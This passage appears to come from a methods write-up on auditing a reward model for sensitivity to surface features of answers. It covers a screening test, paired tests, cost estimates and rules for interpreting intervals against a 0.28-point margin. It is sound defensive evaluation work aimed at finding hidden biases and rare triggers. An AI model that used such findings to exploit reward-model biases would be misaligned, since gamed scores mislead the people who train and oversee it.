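The screen should drop a feature only if its effect is demonstrably small. For each feature, the auditor averages the squared differences from the baseline and subtracts the same figure for the unchanged version. The auditor drops the feature if the upper 95% limit of the result is below 0.28² (0.078). If accidental differences between rewrites have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier examples, the screen drops a harmless feature about four times in five. It would keep a feature whose effect reverses direction, like lists in the toy reward, because squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling.

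Steps 2 and 3 use separate prompts because some features that survive step 2 will have looked important by chance. Measuring them again on the same prompts would partly repeat the error. In step 4, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a feature with no effect has a 98% chance of passing in any one group and an 83% chance of passing in all ten.

Twelve paired tests on 200 answers would take 2,600 texts, about a fifth of the total. These tests are enough to compare each average effect with the margin. Adding 200 control rewrites turns them into the screen in step 2. The paired tests do not show which features interact, and 20 answers per group are too few for a separate verdict on each group.

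Running the 12 paired tests on all 1,000 answers would take 13,000 texts, slightly more than the staged plan. This would give signed effects for every feature in every group, but no interactions between features. The staged plan gives those interactions for the four features kept after the screen, plus a check with a second rewriter, but provides less information about the eight features it drops. For example, the screen would have about a one in five chance of missing a 0.5-point bonus that applied only to German prompts, while the larger set of paired tests would almost certainly detect it. The paired tests are the better choice for an auditor who is mainly worried about rare triggers. Testing all 4,096 combinations of the 12 features would take 409,600 texts, even with just 100 answers.

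Generating 12,000 rewrites would cost about $14 at the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, though longer answers and combinations that need several edits would cost more. Human checking is the larger expense, because reading one text in twenty, at two minutes each, takes 20 hours.

### Reading the result

The 90% interval for each feature in each group leads to one of the following conclusions, again with a margin of 0.28 points.

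| 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.12 | The effect is within the margin |
| 0.06 to 0.20 | There is probably an effect, but it is within the margin |
| −0.15 to 0.40 | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | There is probably an effect, but it may or may not exceed the margin |
| 0.35 to 0.60 | The effect exceeds the margin |

The auditor should conclude that the reward model ignores one of the four features only if the intervals in all ten groups lie inside the margin, results from the second rewriter agree, and the average squared effect is below its limit. The auditor can conclude that the model depends on the feature if even one group is clearly outside the margin after Holm's correction for the number of features and groups. Any other result is inconclusive, and the auditor should say how many more prompts would settle it. For the eight features that the screen dropped, the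 auditor can conclude only that their typical effect across the balanced mix of groups is below 0.28 points.
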